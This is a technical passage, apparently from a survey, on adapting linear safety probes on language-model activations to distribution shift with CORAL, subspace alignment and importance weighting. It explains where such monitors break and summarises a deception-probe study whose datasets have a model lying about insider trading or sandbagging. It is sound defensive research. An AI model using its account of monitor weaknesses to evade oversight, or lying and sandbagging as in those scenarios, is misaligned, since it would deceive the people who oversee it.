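Errors in low-variance directions are especially harmful because whitening magnifies them. In the hallucination study, whitening cut AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790 even within one domain. CORAL's recolouring step would cancel the whitening if the two covariances were equal and known exactly, but with estimated covariances the cancellation is incomplete. If the true variance along a direction is 0.01 in both domains but the estimates are 0.005 and 0.015, CORAL without λ stretches that direction by a factor of 1.7. Whitening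 both domains without recolouring would leave all the amplified noise in place. Sun and colleagues also advise against this, but because the two domains probably occupy different subspaces.

A large sample does not make up for estimating the covariance from an unrelated domain. Sun and colleagues trained object detectors for webcam images on photographs from a better camera. Mean average precision (higher is better) was 62% to 68% when the background mean and covariance came from any of four related image sets, and 38% when they came from 10,000 unrelated photographs.

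### The class gap inside the covariance

Even perfect estimates would not solve a further problem. CORAL matches total covariances, which include the term π(1 − π)δδᵀ from the gap between the classes. The term arises because the harmful mean differs from the overall mean by (1 − π)δ and the harmless mean by −πδ. Averaged over all inputs, these differences contribute

π(1 − π)²δδᵀ + (1 − π)π²δδᵀ = π(1 − π)δδᵀ

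A change in the base rate therefore changes the total covariance even if every harmful and harmless message looks the same as before.

Suppose the class means are 4 apart and the variance within each class is 1. In a source with 50% harmful messages, the total variance along the class direction is 1 + 0.25 × 16 = 5. In a target with 1% harmful messages, it is 1 + 0.0099 × 16 = 1.16. Each class has the same distribution in both domains, but CORAL (with λ = 0) still shrinks the source by about half along the class direction.

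| Harmful share of target | Total variance along the class direction | Factor that CORAL applies to the source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2.44 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 1.02 | 0.45 |

The shrinkage makes the probe overconfident in the target. Because the class gap is now smaller in the training data, the probe needs about twice the weight to produce the same scores, and it then gives the unshrunken target activations scores that are too extreme. Even if the developer avoids the error from centring by keeping the midpoint between the classes in the right place, a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless source messages would flag 0.58% of harmless target messages. In a million messages, false alarms would rise from about 990 to 5,700, though the share of harmful messages missed would fall from 18% to 7%.

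Retraining with an L2 penalty adds another problem. The penalty for using the class direction to the same extent is now 4.3 times as large, so the probe relies more on chance differences between the classes in other directions. Both effects are smaller when the classes are closer together. With a gap of 1.5 standard deviations, typical of the hallucination datasets, CORAL would shrink the class direction by 19% instead of 52%.

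As with centring, leaving the harmful examples out of the source estimate helps if harm is rare in the target. The developer then applies the resulting map to both classes. In the example, this gives a source variance of 1 and a target variance of 1.16, so the false stretch is only 8%. If a wave of attacks raised the harmful share of target messages to 20%, the target variance would rise to 3.56, and CORAL would again stretch the source too much, by a factor of 1.9.

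Another option is linear discriminant analysis, whose source weights are C_S⁻¹δ. For the target, Sun and colleagues propose the CORAL version, C_T^(−1/2) C_S^(−1/2) δ. They assume that δ is the same in both domains but acknowledge that it may not be. If it is, the weights C_T⁻¹δ are a better choice. The extra term π(1 − π)δδᵀ in C_T changes the length of this vector but not its direction, so the base rate doesn't affect the ranking. The developer would still have to set the threshold separately.

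### Gains on frozen image and speech features

The original experiments come close to the situation of a probe, because several of them trained a linear classifier on features from a frozen network. Sun and colleagues used a linear support vector machine and tested these features:

| Features | Source–target pairs | Mean accuracy without adaptation | Mean accuracy with CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed image features | 12 | 37.8% | 46.7% |
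| AlexNet, an image network, as pre-trained | 6 | 64.4% | 66.9% |
| AlexNet, fine-tuned on the source | 6 | 65.5% | 69.4% |
| Word counts in product reviews | 4 | 76.7% | 78.0% |

The improvement was small on the pre-trained network and even smaller on text. The researchers suggest that word counts are too sparse and weakly correlated for CORAL to help much, and they left neural text features to future work. Every domain in the review data had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the class gap could not cause the base-rate error described above.

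*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations* (Thani, Singh and Singh, 2026) uses CORAL with a safety classifier that more closely resembles a probe. The researchers averaged the features of Wav2Vec 2.0, a pre-trained speech model, over each recording and trained a penalised logistic regression to recognise synthetic speech. Before applying CORAL, they reduced the 1,024 features to 512 using the source labels, and then to 256 with PCA fitted on both domains.

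Adding CORAL as the last step raised accuracy on a second dataset from 59.5% to 62.7%, and AUROC from 0.638 to 0.696. The gain averaged 3.1 points over ten random splits. A figure caption in the paper lists CORAL's gain as 7.0 points, which conflicts with both results. The adapted classifier still fell far short of the 95% to 96% that the same pipeline reached within each dataset.

Two details make the gain hard to interpret. The source contained 9,005 synthetic and 1,002 genuine recordings, while the target was balanced, so part of the difference in covariance came from the different class proportions. The paper also replaces the symmetric square roots with triangular Cholesky factors, but the printed formula multiplies them in an order that does not generally produce the target covariance. Unless the code differs from the formula, the experiment tested a modified version of CORAL.

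### Mixed results on malware and defects

CORAL can make one classifier more accurate and another less accurate on the same data. Islam and Khan (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection*, trained five classifiers based on decision trees to recognise malicious apps from the permissions they request. The source dataset had 1,168 apps and the target dataset had 29,332, with 85 permissions in common. CORAL raised CatBoost's accuracy from 84.5% to 90.2% and another classifier's from 83.1% to 87.5%. The other three became less accurate, including a random forest that fell from 86.6% to 73.6%.

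With only 85 features, estimation error is unlikely to have caused the losses. Class rates can't explain them either, because about half the apps in each dataset were malicious. One possible cause is that the permissions are yes-or-no features. CORAL turns them into continuous values in the source, but the target values still take only two levels, and decision trees depend on exact cut-off points. A linear probe has no such cut-offs for individual features, so it may not fail as the random forest did. The relationship between permissions and malware also seemed to differ between the datasets, which matching covariances cannot correct. The permission to read a phone's state pointed mostly to malware in the larger dataset but to either class in the smaller one, depending on the app's other permissions. Without target labels, a developer would not have known which of the five classifiers to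 adapt.

Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, tested CORAL on three manufacturing-defect detectors that use features from a frozen image network. The detectors learn only from normal products, and the researchers also estimated the target covariance from normal products, so changes in the defect rate could not distort it. On benchmarks with altered lighting or viewpoint, CORAL based on eight target images raised the AUROC for finding defective products by 1.8 points but lowered the score for locating the defect within the image by 2.8 points.

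Using all the normal target images changed these figures only slightly, to a gain of 3.0 and a loss of 2.7, so a shortage of data was not the main limitation. On two benchmarks without a deliberate shift, localisation fell further, by 3.8 points. The researchers' own method, which estimates a separate correction for each position in the image, gained 12.9 points in detection and 3.4 in localisation on the shifted benchmarks. This suggests that a single map for all positions was too coarse. A probe that reads every token with the same weights could face a similar problem if a shift affects some tokens, such as those in code blocks, more than others.

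### Language model activations

None of these experiments used a language model's activations. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did, though for a different task from most safety probes. Its method looks for the steps that caused an AI agent to fail. It averages the activations of Qwen3.5-27B over each step, reduces them to 64 dimensions with PCA, and learns how successful runs usually develop. It then gives high scores to steps in a failed run that depart from this pattern.

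The researchers trained the system on about 100 successful runs of a single tool-using agent, then used CORAL to adapt it to 184 failed runs by teams of agents based on another model, GPT-4o. The system identified the faulty steps with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.584 for GPT-5 reading the same runs as text. This comparison doesn't show how much CORAL contributed, because the system differs from GPT-5 in almost every respect. Another component, which damps unfamiliar changes between steps, raised AUROC on the new runs by 0.172.

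The 0.758 result also depends on fitting CORAL to the same failed runs that the researchers used for testing. When they estimated the target covariance from four fifths of the runs and tested on the remaining fifth, every measure got worse, although the system remained competitive with GPT-5. They attribute the drop to the smaller sample and to test runs no longer influencing their own alignment. A live monitor that must score each message as it arrives is closer to this held-out test, because it has to estimate the covariance from earlier traffic.

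## Subspace alignment and the choice of directions

CORAL is least reliable in directions where the activations barely vary, because whitening magnifies estimation errors there. Subspace methods avoid this problem by discarding those directions and adapting the classifier within the subspace spanned by the top principal components. Fernando, Habrard and colleagues (2013) proposed one of the simplest versions, subspace alignment, in *Unsupervised Visual Domain Adaptation Using Subspace Alignment*.

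### Aligning two sets of components

The method has five steps:

1. Standardise each domain with its own means and standard deviations.
2. Find the top k principal components of each domain. Call them P_s and P_t, matrices with one component per column.
3. Compute M = P_sᵀP_t. Each entry is the cosine of the angle between one source component and one target component.
4. Convert each source activation x to k coordinates, MᵀP_sᵀx, and train the probe on these.
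5. Convert each target activation to the coordinates P_tᵀx and apply the probe.

This choice of M brings P_sM as close as possible to P_t, as measured by the sum of squared differences between their entries. Substituting it into step 4 gives the source coordinates as

P_tᵀ(P_sP_sᵀx).

The part in brackets is the source activation x projected onto the source's top k components. Subspace alignment then expresses the result in the target's components. The order and signs of the components cancel out. If k equals the number of features, the projection removes nothing, and the method only standardises the domains. Subspace alignment can only correct for a class direction that rotates out of the source subspace, because the source and target subspaces are the same when the direction rotates within it.

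### An example with three directions

Suppose activations vary along three perpendicular directions. The first encodes topic and has a variance of 9. The second is the class direction, with a variance of 1 within each class and class means 2.5 apart. The third encodes style and has a variance of 1.5. Half of the source messages are harmful, so the total variance along the class direction is 1 + 0.25 × 6.25 = 2.56. With k = 2, PCA keeps the topic and class directions and drops the style direction. This example omits the rescaling in step 1.

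| Change in the target | Cosine between the second components, ignoring sign | AUROC, old probe | AUROC, subspace alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Class and style directions turn by 60° | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Class and style directions turn by 120° | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Harmful share falls from 50% to 1% | 0 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the method multiplies the source's class coordinate by 0.5 and trains the probe on the result. The target's second component is the new class direction, so the probe recovers the full separation. But its scores are about twice as extreme as before, which matters if the threshold is not at the midpoint between the classes.

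The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so PCA gives the same result for a turn of 120° as for a turn of 60° the other way. The method uses the smaller turn, so it reverses the ranking when the true turn is 120°.

In the last row, only the base rate changes. The variance along the class direction falls to 1.06, below that of style, so PCA on the target keeps topic and style. The source's class direction is perpendicular to both, so M multiplies the class coordinate by zero and the probe has no class signal to learn from. In this example, the failure begins when the harmful share drops below about 9%. Keeping all three components would prevent it, but would also remove the benefit in the second row.

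### Geodesic flow kernel and transfer component analysis

The geodesic flow kernel, which Gong, Shi and colleagues (2012) introduced in *Geodesic Flow Kernel for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, is a compromise between the two subspaces. It follows the shortest path from the source subspace to the target subspace and projects each activation onto every subspace along the way. The total similarity of two activations x and y over these infinitely many subspaces has a simple formula, xᵀGy. For a linear probe, using this kernel is equivalent to multiplying the activations of both domains by G^(1/2) before training. Suppose a source direction and its closest match in the target are an angle θ apart, in radians. Up to a constant factor, G then has a weight of ½(1 + sin θ/θ) for the direction halfway between them and ½(1 − sin θ/θ) for the perpendicular direction in the same plane. For an angle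 of 90°, the weights are 0.82 and 0.18, so a penalised probe relies mostly on the halfway direction. Gong and colleagues also used the angles between subspaces, together with differences in how the data spread along them, to rank possible source domains without target labels.

In *Domain Adaptation via Transfer Component Analysis*, Pan, Tsang and colleagues (2011) look for directions that the domains share instead of comparing two separate sets of components. They choose directions that preserve much of the variance while keeping the domain means close together. They can first apply a nonlinear transformation, so that matching the means also matches other aspects of the distributions. They assume that the labelling rules will roughly agree once the input distributions match. Because a change in the base rate moves the overall mean along the class direction, the method may discard that direction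 as a difference between domains. If the developer centres each domain first, the linear version reduces to PCA on the pooled data.

Aligned components can still have different variances in the two domains. *Subspace Distribution Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Sun and Saenko, 2015) adds a step that rescales the source variances to match the target's, and shows that subspace alignment and the geodesic flow kernel are special cases of the method that omit this step. The rescaling uses total variances, so it reintroduces CORAL's error when the base rate changes.

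### Results on images

*Subspace Alignment For Domain Adaptation* (Fernando, Habrard and colleagues, 2014), an extended version of their earlier paper, compares these methods on hand-designed image features. The table shows the mean accuracy of a linear support vector machine on two sets of tests. The first covers 12 pairings of product photos, digital camera images, webcam images and the Caltech collection. The second covers six pairings of ImageNet, LabelMe and Caltech-256.

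| Method | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Source's components for both domains | 42.2% | 47.3% |
| Target's components for both domains | 42.3% | 46.6% |
| Geodesic flow kernel | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Transfer component analysis | 44.1% | 44.9% |
| Subspace alignment | 45.9% | 50.1% |

Subspace alignment did best in both sets, but about half of its gain in the first set and 40% in the second came from dropping low-variance directions. Projecting both domains onto the same components, without any alignment, produced that share of the gain.

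Subspace alignment made the source and target domains much harder to tell apart, but it improved object recognition only modestly. In the first set of tests, a linear classifier distinguished source from target images with 98% accuracy before alignment and 53%, close to chance, afterward. Object recognition accuracy rose by only 7 points.

The developer has to choose k. Fernando and colleagues tried each value up to a maximum and kept the one with the best cross-validated accuracy on the source, usually between 10 and 50. The maximum comes from a bound on how much sampling error can change the alignment. The bound grows as the gap in variance between the last component kept and the first one dropped shrinks. In their one example, they allowed a deviation of 100,000 between two matrices that cannot differ by more than about 10, so the bound is a rule of thumb rather than a guarantee. Source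 accuracy also cannot show whether the chosen components still carry the class signal in the target.

### Variance as a guide to the class signal

All three methods favour directions with high variance, regardless of what causes the variance. Pan and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the highest-variance direction was useless for classification. A nearest-neighbour classifier scored 48% on that direction and 82% on the one chosen by transfer component analysis. On another artificial dataset, transfer component analysis reduced accuracy from 69% to 56%, while a version that also used the source labels raised it to 79%. When the class directions of the two domains differed, the version with source labels scored 68%, compared with 90% for the version without them.

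Using source labels to choose directions also gave mixed results on real images. Gong and colleagues replaced the source's PCA with partial least squares, which uses labels, and mean accuracy over eight pairings rose from 38.5% to 41.9%. When Fernando and colleagues made the same replacement in subspace alignment, accuracy fell from 44.2% to 38.7%. When they kept PCA but first used the source labels to transform the data, accuracy rose from 44.2% to 48.9%. Source labels can help preserve the class signal, but they can also favour directions that work only in the source.

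In language model activations, the class direction may hold only a few percent of the variance, as in the hallucination data, and topic, length and format can easily account for more. The class direction may also be spread over many components, in which case keeping the top k preserves only part of it, and that part can differ between domains. Live traffic that covers more topics than the training set adds variance in other directions, which can push parts of the class signal out of the top k.

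Sampling error makes the cut-off itself uncertain. For normally distributed activations, the typical error in the angle between two components with variances a and b is roughly

√(ab) / (|a − b|√n)

radians, where n is the number of examples. If the last component kept has a variance of 1.1 and the first one dropped has a variance of 1.0, the error is about 28° with 450 examples and 6° with 10,000. Errors among the components that the developer keeps do no harm, because M corrects for them. An error across the cut-off can exchange signal for noise.

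### Deception probes on selected components

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested directly which components help a probe transfer. They used activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over each response. The source dataset, Roleplaying, puts the model in simple scenarios where it could lie. After the researchers removed ambiguous responses, it had 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones. They tested the probes on three other datasets:

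- In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit having used inside information.
- In Insider Trading Confirm, the model has already hidden this, and someone asks it to confirm that it did nothing wrong.
- In Sandbagging, the model has instructions to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

A logistic regression trained on the full source activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on Insider Trading Report, 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm and 0.606 on Sandbagging. The researchers then took the source's top 100 principal components and trained a new probe on each target's labels within that subspace. These probes had AUROCs of 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, respectively. The 100 components therefore contain the class signal for every target, and the source probe does worse because it weights them badly. Keeping 100 components is a generous cut-off, since 231 source examples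 can span at most 230.

To test whether source labels could produce a better probe, Yoo and Skapars used a greedy algorithm to search for good subsets of components. Each step adds the component that most improves AUROC on the target, and the search stops when no component adds more than 0.001. They always fitted the probe's weights to source data. The selected subsets averaged 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. They tested each subset on a fifth of the target data, which they had held out from the search.

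| Training labels | Components | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | No selection (full activations) | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source | 19 chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Source | Greedy choice using target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target | Top 100 | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The greedy result shows that a probe trained on source labels can work well if it uses the right components. The greedy method is not practical, because a developer with that many target labels could train on them directly and get a slightly better probe.

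No simpler rule for choosing components matched it on all three datasets. Taking the same number of highest-variance components worked as well on Insider Trading Confirm, where the original probe already transferred, but much worse on the other two. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the source probe gave about the same results as using the full activations. Choosing those with the largest weights in a target-trained probe worked well on Insider Trading Report but scored below chance on Sandbagging. Some components must therefore help separate the classes in both the source and target datasets but need different weights in each, which is conditional shift.

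The lists of chosen components show that variance matters little. Eight of the 15 components that the source probe weighted most heavily were among the ten with the highest variance, but only three of the 35 greedy selections were. The median greedy selection ranked 53rd out of 100 by variance, about what a random choice would give. The two insider trading datasets had no selected component in common, so the search did not find one set of components that works for deception in general.

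Yoo and Skapars then tried to choose components without any target data. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how the two groups differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. One highly rated component contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. No component scored above 6, and the researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

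A probe trained on those 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the full activations and the greedy choice on Insider Trading Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging. The improvement on Sandbagging, from 0.606 to 0.662, is small given that each figure has a sampling error of about 0.02. On these two datasets, the 19 components also did better than the 19 with the highest variance, and on all three datasets they did better than the remaining 81. The researchers did not compare them with random sets of 19. Since the high-variance components transferred badly, simply avoiding them might also have helped.

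This method selects directions from the source without aligning the domains. It doesn't compute the target's components or use unlabelled target activations, and its best result needs target labels. The findings still suggest a problem for subspace alignment on probes. With k = 20, subspace alignment would drop 30 of the 35 greedily selected source components and keep the ones that the failing probe relied on most. With k = 100, it would keep both the useful components and the misleading ones. Unlabelled traffic could help remove a misleading component that hardly varies in the target, but not one that varies as much there as in the source.

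Yoo and Skapars did not run subspace alignment, the geodesic flow kernel or transfer component analysis, so it is unknown how well these methods work on the same data. They also tested only one model, one layer and one source dataset. They reported AUROC rather than error rates at a fixed threshold, and they standardised the target data using only the source's statistics.

### Alignment to text in vision-language models

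Subspace alignment has recently worked well where text can supply the class directions. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space and labels an image with the closest class description. Noise, blur or bad weather moves the image representations away from the descriptions. The method uses the main directions of the class descriptions as a fixed reference. As unlabelled images arrive, it adjusts the image encoder's normalisation layers to minimise the sum of sin²θ over the angles θ between the image and text subspaces. This sum equals the mismatch that remains in ordinary subspace alignment after choosing the best M. The method then projects the images onto the text subspace, which removes details such as background colour, and refines the model using the model's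 own predictions.

On a version of ImageNet with 15 types of image corruption, accuracy was 24.5% without adaptation, 30.1% with the best earlier method and 32.2% with this one. Accuracy also depended on the number of directions. It fell with fewer than 64, and again as the number approached all 512, when the projection no longer filtered anything out. When the model had to adapt to each image separately, the gains across three benchmarks were less than one percentage point.

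A probe's target activations have no such class descriptions, so the developer would have to take the reference directions from the source data. Adjusting the normalisation layers would also change the monitored model. The projection leaves the model unchanged, but accuracy dropped considerably when Zeng and colleagues used it without first aligning the subspaces.

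## Importance weighting

Importance weighting changes how much each source example counts, whereas centring, CORAL and subspace alignment transform the activations. If cooking questions make up 10% of the training data but 70% of live traffic, each cooking example counts seven times. A developer can use these weights to retrain a probe, estimate its error in the target domain or reset its threshold.

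### Target error from source examples

Let ℓ(x, y) be a probe's loss on an activation x with label y, such as the logistic loss, or 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The average loss in the target is

E_T[ℓ] = ∫ p_t(x) E_T[ℓ | x] dx.

Under covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same in both domains, so E_T[ℓ | x] equals E_S[ℓ | x]. Multiplying and dividing by p_s(x) gives

E_T[ℓ] = ∫ p_s(x) · (p_t(x)/p_s(x)) · E_S[ℓ | x] dx = E_S[r(x) ℓ(x, y)],

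where r(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x) is the density ratio. The right side needs labels only from the source, and the ratio itself needs no labels at all. To adapt a probe, the developer multiplies each source example's loss by r(xᵢ) and trains as usual.

The derivation requires covariate shift and overlap. Overlap here means only that p_s(x) is above zero wherever p_t(x) is. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing theoretical work also requires the density ratio to be either bounded or known exactly.

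Suppose 90% of a probe's training messages concern code and 10% concern other topics, while live traffic is 30% code and 70% other topics. The weights are 1/3 for code and 7 for the rest. If the probe errs on 2% of code messages and 10% of other messages, its source error is 2.8%. The weighted source error is 0.9 × 1/3 × 2% + 0.1 × 7 × 10% = 7.6%, which equals its target error. Under conditional shift, the formula would still give 7.6%, even if the true target error were different.

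Weighting also wastes data. The effective sample size,

(Σ rᵢ)² / Σ rᵢ²,

is the number of equally weighted examples that a weighted sample is worth. With 1,000 source messages in the example above, it is 1,000²/5,000 = 200, because 100 messages carry 70% of the weight.

### Estimating the ratio

The developer doesn't need to estimate the two densities separately. The usual shortcut is to train a second classifier to tell target activations from source activations. Let q(x) be the probability it gives to "target", with n_s source and n_t target examples in its training set. By Bayes' rule, its odds are the density ratio multiplied by n_t/n_s, so

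r(x) = (n_s/n_t) · q(x) / (1 − q(x)).

With 1,000 source and 100,000 target examples, an activation that is equally common in both domains has target-to-source odds of 100, which the correction reduces to a weight of 1. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) omits the correction because its method uses only the relative sizes of the weights. The correction matters if the developer clips weights at fixed limits. It also matters when training with an L2 penalty, because making every weight 100 times larger has the same effect as dividing the penalty strength λ by 100. Correct weights average 1 over the source examples, which gives a quick check on the estimate.

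Other estimators fit the ratio directly:

- Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the weighted source average match the target average, usually after a kernel has mapped the activations to a richer set of features.
- KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, models the ratio as a sum of kernel functions. It maximises the average log ratio over the target while keeping the average ratio over the source at 1.
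- uLSIF, unconstrained least-squares importance fitting, uses the same kind of model but minimises its squared error over the source. Expanding the square leaves ½E_S[r̂²] − E_T[r̂] plus a constant, where r̂ is the estimated ratio, so the developer can find the minimum by solving one set of linear equations.

All three remain in use, and the software described in *Distribution Comparison Through Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) implements them.

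### When the mix of examples matters

Importance weighting may not improve a probe even when the weights are exact. Suppose some setting of the probe's parameters gives the true P(y|x) for every activation. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) shows that this setting minimises the expected logistic loss at each activation, and therefore over any mix of activations. Training with or without weights then converges to the same probe, and the weights only add noise. This point goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). Weighting helps when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true P(y|x) for every activation, because the best setting then depends on which activations are common.

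Linear probes are probably always misspecified to some degree. For example, alarming words such as "kill" might be weak evidence of harm in messages about code but strong evidence in other messages, and a linear probe must give them the same weight in both. A probe trained mostly on messages about code gives these words little weight. Counting each of the other messages seven times in training raises that weight, so the probe fits the target better and the source worse.

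A compromise between full weighting and none is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. In the example with code, square roots turn the weights into 0.58 and 2.65. Messages on other topics then make up 34% of the weighted sample instead of 70%, and the effective sample size is 615 instead of 200. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best power depends on unknowns including the severity of the shift, the noise and the accuracy of the estimated ratio. Developers often choose the power by importance-weighted cross-validation, which applies the full weights to errors on held-out source examples, so if a few examples carry most of the weight, the choice depends mostly on them.

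### Training data that the probe can separate

Misspecification matters because a simple model has to make some mistakes, and the weights determine where it makes them. A classifier that can fit every training example doesn't have to make this trade-off. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested how weights affect such classifiers in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to distinguish 5,000 cat images from 5,000 dog images, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number was no longer clearly related to the weights. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, whereas developers typically stop after three or four.

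The cause is the shape of the logistic loss. If an example has a large score s on the correct side, its loss is about e^(−s), and its weighted loss is

r e^(−s) = e^(−(s − ln r)).

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the score by 5.5. When a linear classifier can separate the training data and is trained without a regularization penalty, training keeps increasing the size of its scores without limit, so a fixed difference of 5.5 eventually becomes negligible. The boundary settles on the maximum-margin separator, the one farthest from the nearest examples of either class, and repeating an example 256 times does not move that separator. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give the theory for both linear classifiers and neural networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

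An L2 penalty stops the scores from growing. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it restored part of the effect of importance weighting, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that the penalty's strength then controls how much the importance weights matter, although the two have no obvious connection, and that developers have no principled way to choose it.

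This applies directly to a probe with 4,096 features and 450 training prompts, since a linear rule can almost always separate so few examples. At the minimum of the weighted, penalised loss, the probe's weights are

w = (1/2λ) Σ rᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ.

A strong penalty keeps every predicted probability pᵢ near ½, so each example contributes in proportion to its weight rᵢ. If the penalty is weak, a heavily weighted example gets a probability very close to its label, and the factor yᵢ − pᵢ shrinks enough to cancel most of the extra weight.

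The table shows the size of this effect in an idealised case with 4,096 standardised features, training activations at right angles to one another and no constant b. Each score is the probe's output in favour of the correct label.

| Penalty λ | Score, weight 1 | Score, weight 10 | Relative contribution to w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.65 | 3.38 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.45 | 8.48 | 1.3 |
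| 0.0005 | 12.7 | 14.8 | 1.2 |

At a λ of 0.5, a common software default, an example that should count ten times as much counts only 1.3 times as much. The figures will differ for real activations because they overlap, but a developer who adds weights to an existing training script may see almost no change because of this default.

The developer can instead use a stronger penalty, stop training early, or sample the training set in proportion to the weights. Byrd and Lipton found that leaving out part of a class changed the classifier's predictions while weighting did not, but leaving out examples discards data. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) changes the loss so that it falls as a power of the score instead of exponentially. If the loss falls as 1/s, where s is the score, and the examples are at right angles, each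 example's contribution is proportional to the cube root of its weight, however long training continues. Cubing the weights would then restore the intended proportions, and the paper's theorem for training sets with one rare class also uses cubed weights. On image datasets, the new loss raised test accuracy by up to 9% compared with the weighted standard loss.

### Small shifts in thousands of dimensions

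High dimension also damages the weights themselves. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, work out a simple case. The source activations have d independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target, every mean is 0.1 instead. The ratio is

r(x) = exp(0.1 Σⱼ xⱼ − 0.005 d).

For a large sample, the effective share of the examples is 1/E_S[r²]. Since E_S[r²] = exp(0.01 d) here, the share is exp(−0.01 d).

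| Features | Distance between the means | AUROC for telling the domains apart | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 256 | 1.6 | 0.87 | 0.077 |
| 1,024 | 3.2 | 0.99 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4,096 | 6.4 | above 0.9999 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation is barely noticeable in a single feature, but the same shift in all 4,096 features leaves almost no overlap between source and target activations. Along the line between the two means, a typical target activation lies 6.4 standard deviations from the source mean, while the most extreme of 10,000 source activations lies only about 3.9 away. Importance weighting would therefore put nearly all of the weight on a handful of source examples, and even those would not resemble typical target traffic.

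Flattening the weights by raising them to a power γ below 1 increases the effective sample size but gives up most of the correction. The effective share of the sample becomes exp(−0.01 γ² d), and the weighted source mean moves only a fraction γ of the way to the target mean. With 4,096 features, an effective share of one tenth requires γ = 0.24, which leaves 76% of the shift uncorrected.

Real activations have correlated features, so the effective share does not depend on the number of dimensions alone. For two normal distributions with the same covariance Σ and means that differ by δ, the share is exp(−δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). A shift that only slightly lowers the share along a direction in which activations vary widely can reduce it to nearly zero along a direction in which they barely vary.

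Centring also removes a constant shift like this one, without losing any examples. It assumes that the boundary between harmful and harmless moved with the activations, while weighting assumes that the boundary stayed where it was. The unlabelled activations fit both assumptions equally well, so the choice has to depend on what caused the shift. An update to the monitored model is a reason to use centring, and a change in topics is a reason to use weighting.

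So far we have assumed that the ratio is known exactly. Estimating it adds more error, and Stojanov, Gong and colleagues (2019) warn in *Low-Dimensional Density Ratio Estimation for Covariate Shift Correction* that estimated ratios can vary widely in high dimensions. A common remedy for both problems is to estimate the ratio from a few features. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that selecting features or projecting onto fewer dimensions never lowers the effective share in the large-sample limit, provided the developer chooses the projection using separate data.

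They also tested this on ten tabular datasets with 32 or 40 features, many of them pure noise, after creating shifts that reduced the effective sample size to less than 1% of the actual sample. Decision trees trained on a few selected features with estimated weights did better than trees trained on all the features, and often better even than trees trained on all the features with the true weights. Most of the harm therefore came from the small effective sample, not from errors in the estimated weights.

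Reducing dimensions can still discard the class signal or violate the covariate shift assumption. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* by using the source labels to learn a small set of features that predict the label before estimating the ratio. They point out that a shift in an irrelevant feature, such as message length when length is unrelated to harm, makes the weights more variable without improving the classifier. In their experiments on six datasets, combining learned features with weights gave the highest mean accuracy of four variants.

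Reducing the number of dimensions also helps a great deal in their theory, though the guarantees remain weak. For moderately smooth functions (a smoothness of 2 in their notation), halving the bound on the excess error takes about 260,000 times as much data with 32 features, and 2^2050 times as much with 4,096 features.

### Weighted calibration of safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested using density ratios on the activations of safety classifiers to adjust conformal prediction. Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The cutoff for including a label is set using the classifier's scores on labelled calibration examples, which must come from the same distribution as new inputs.

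Tibshirani and colleagues had extended the method to covariate shift by weighting each calibration example by its density ratio. They tested it on aircraft wing measurements with only five features. Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contained the true value, fell from 90% to 82% under an artificial shift and returned to 91% with either true or estimated weights. With the weights, coverage varied more between trials than it had without a shift, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

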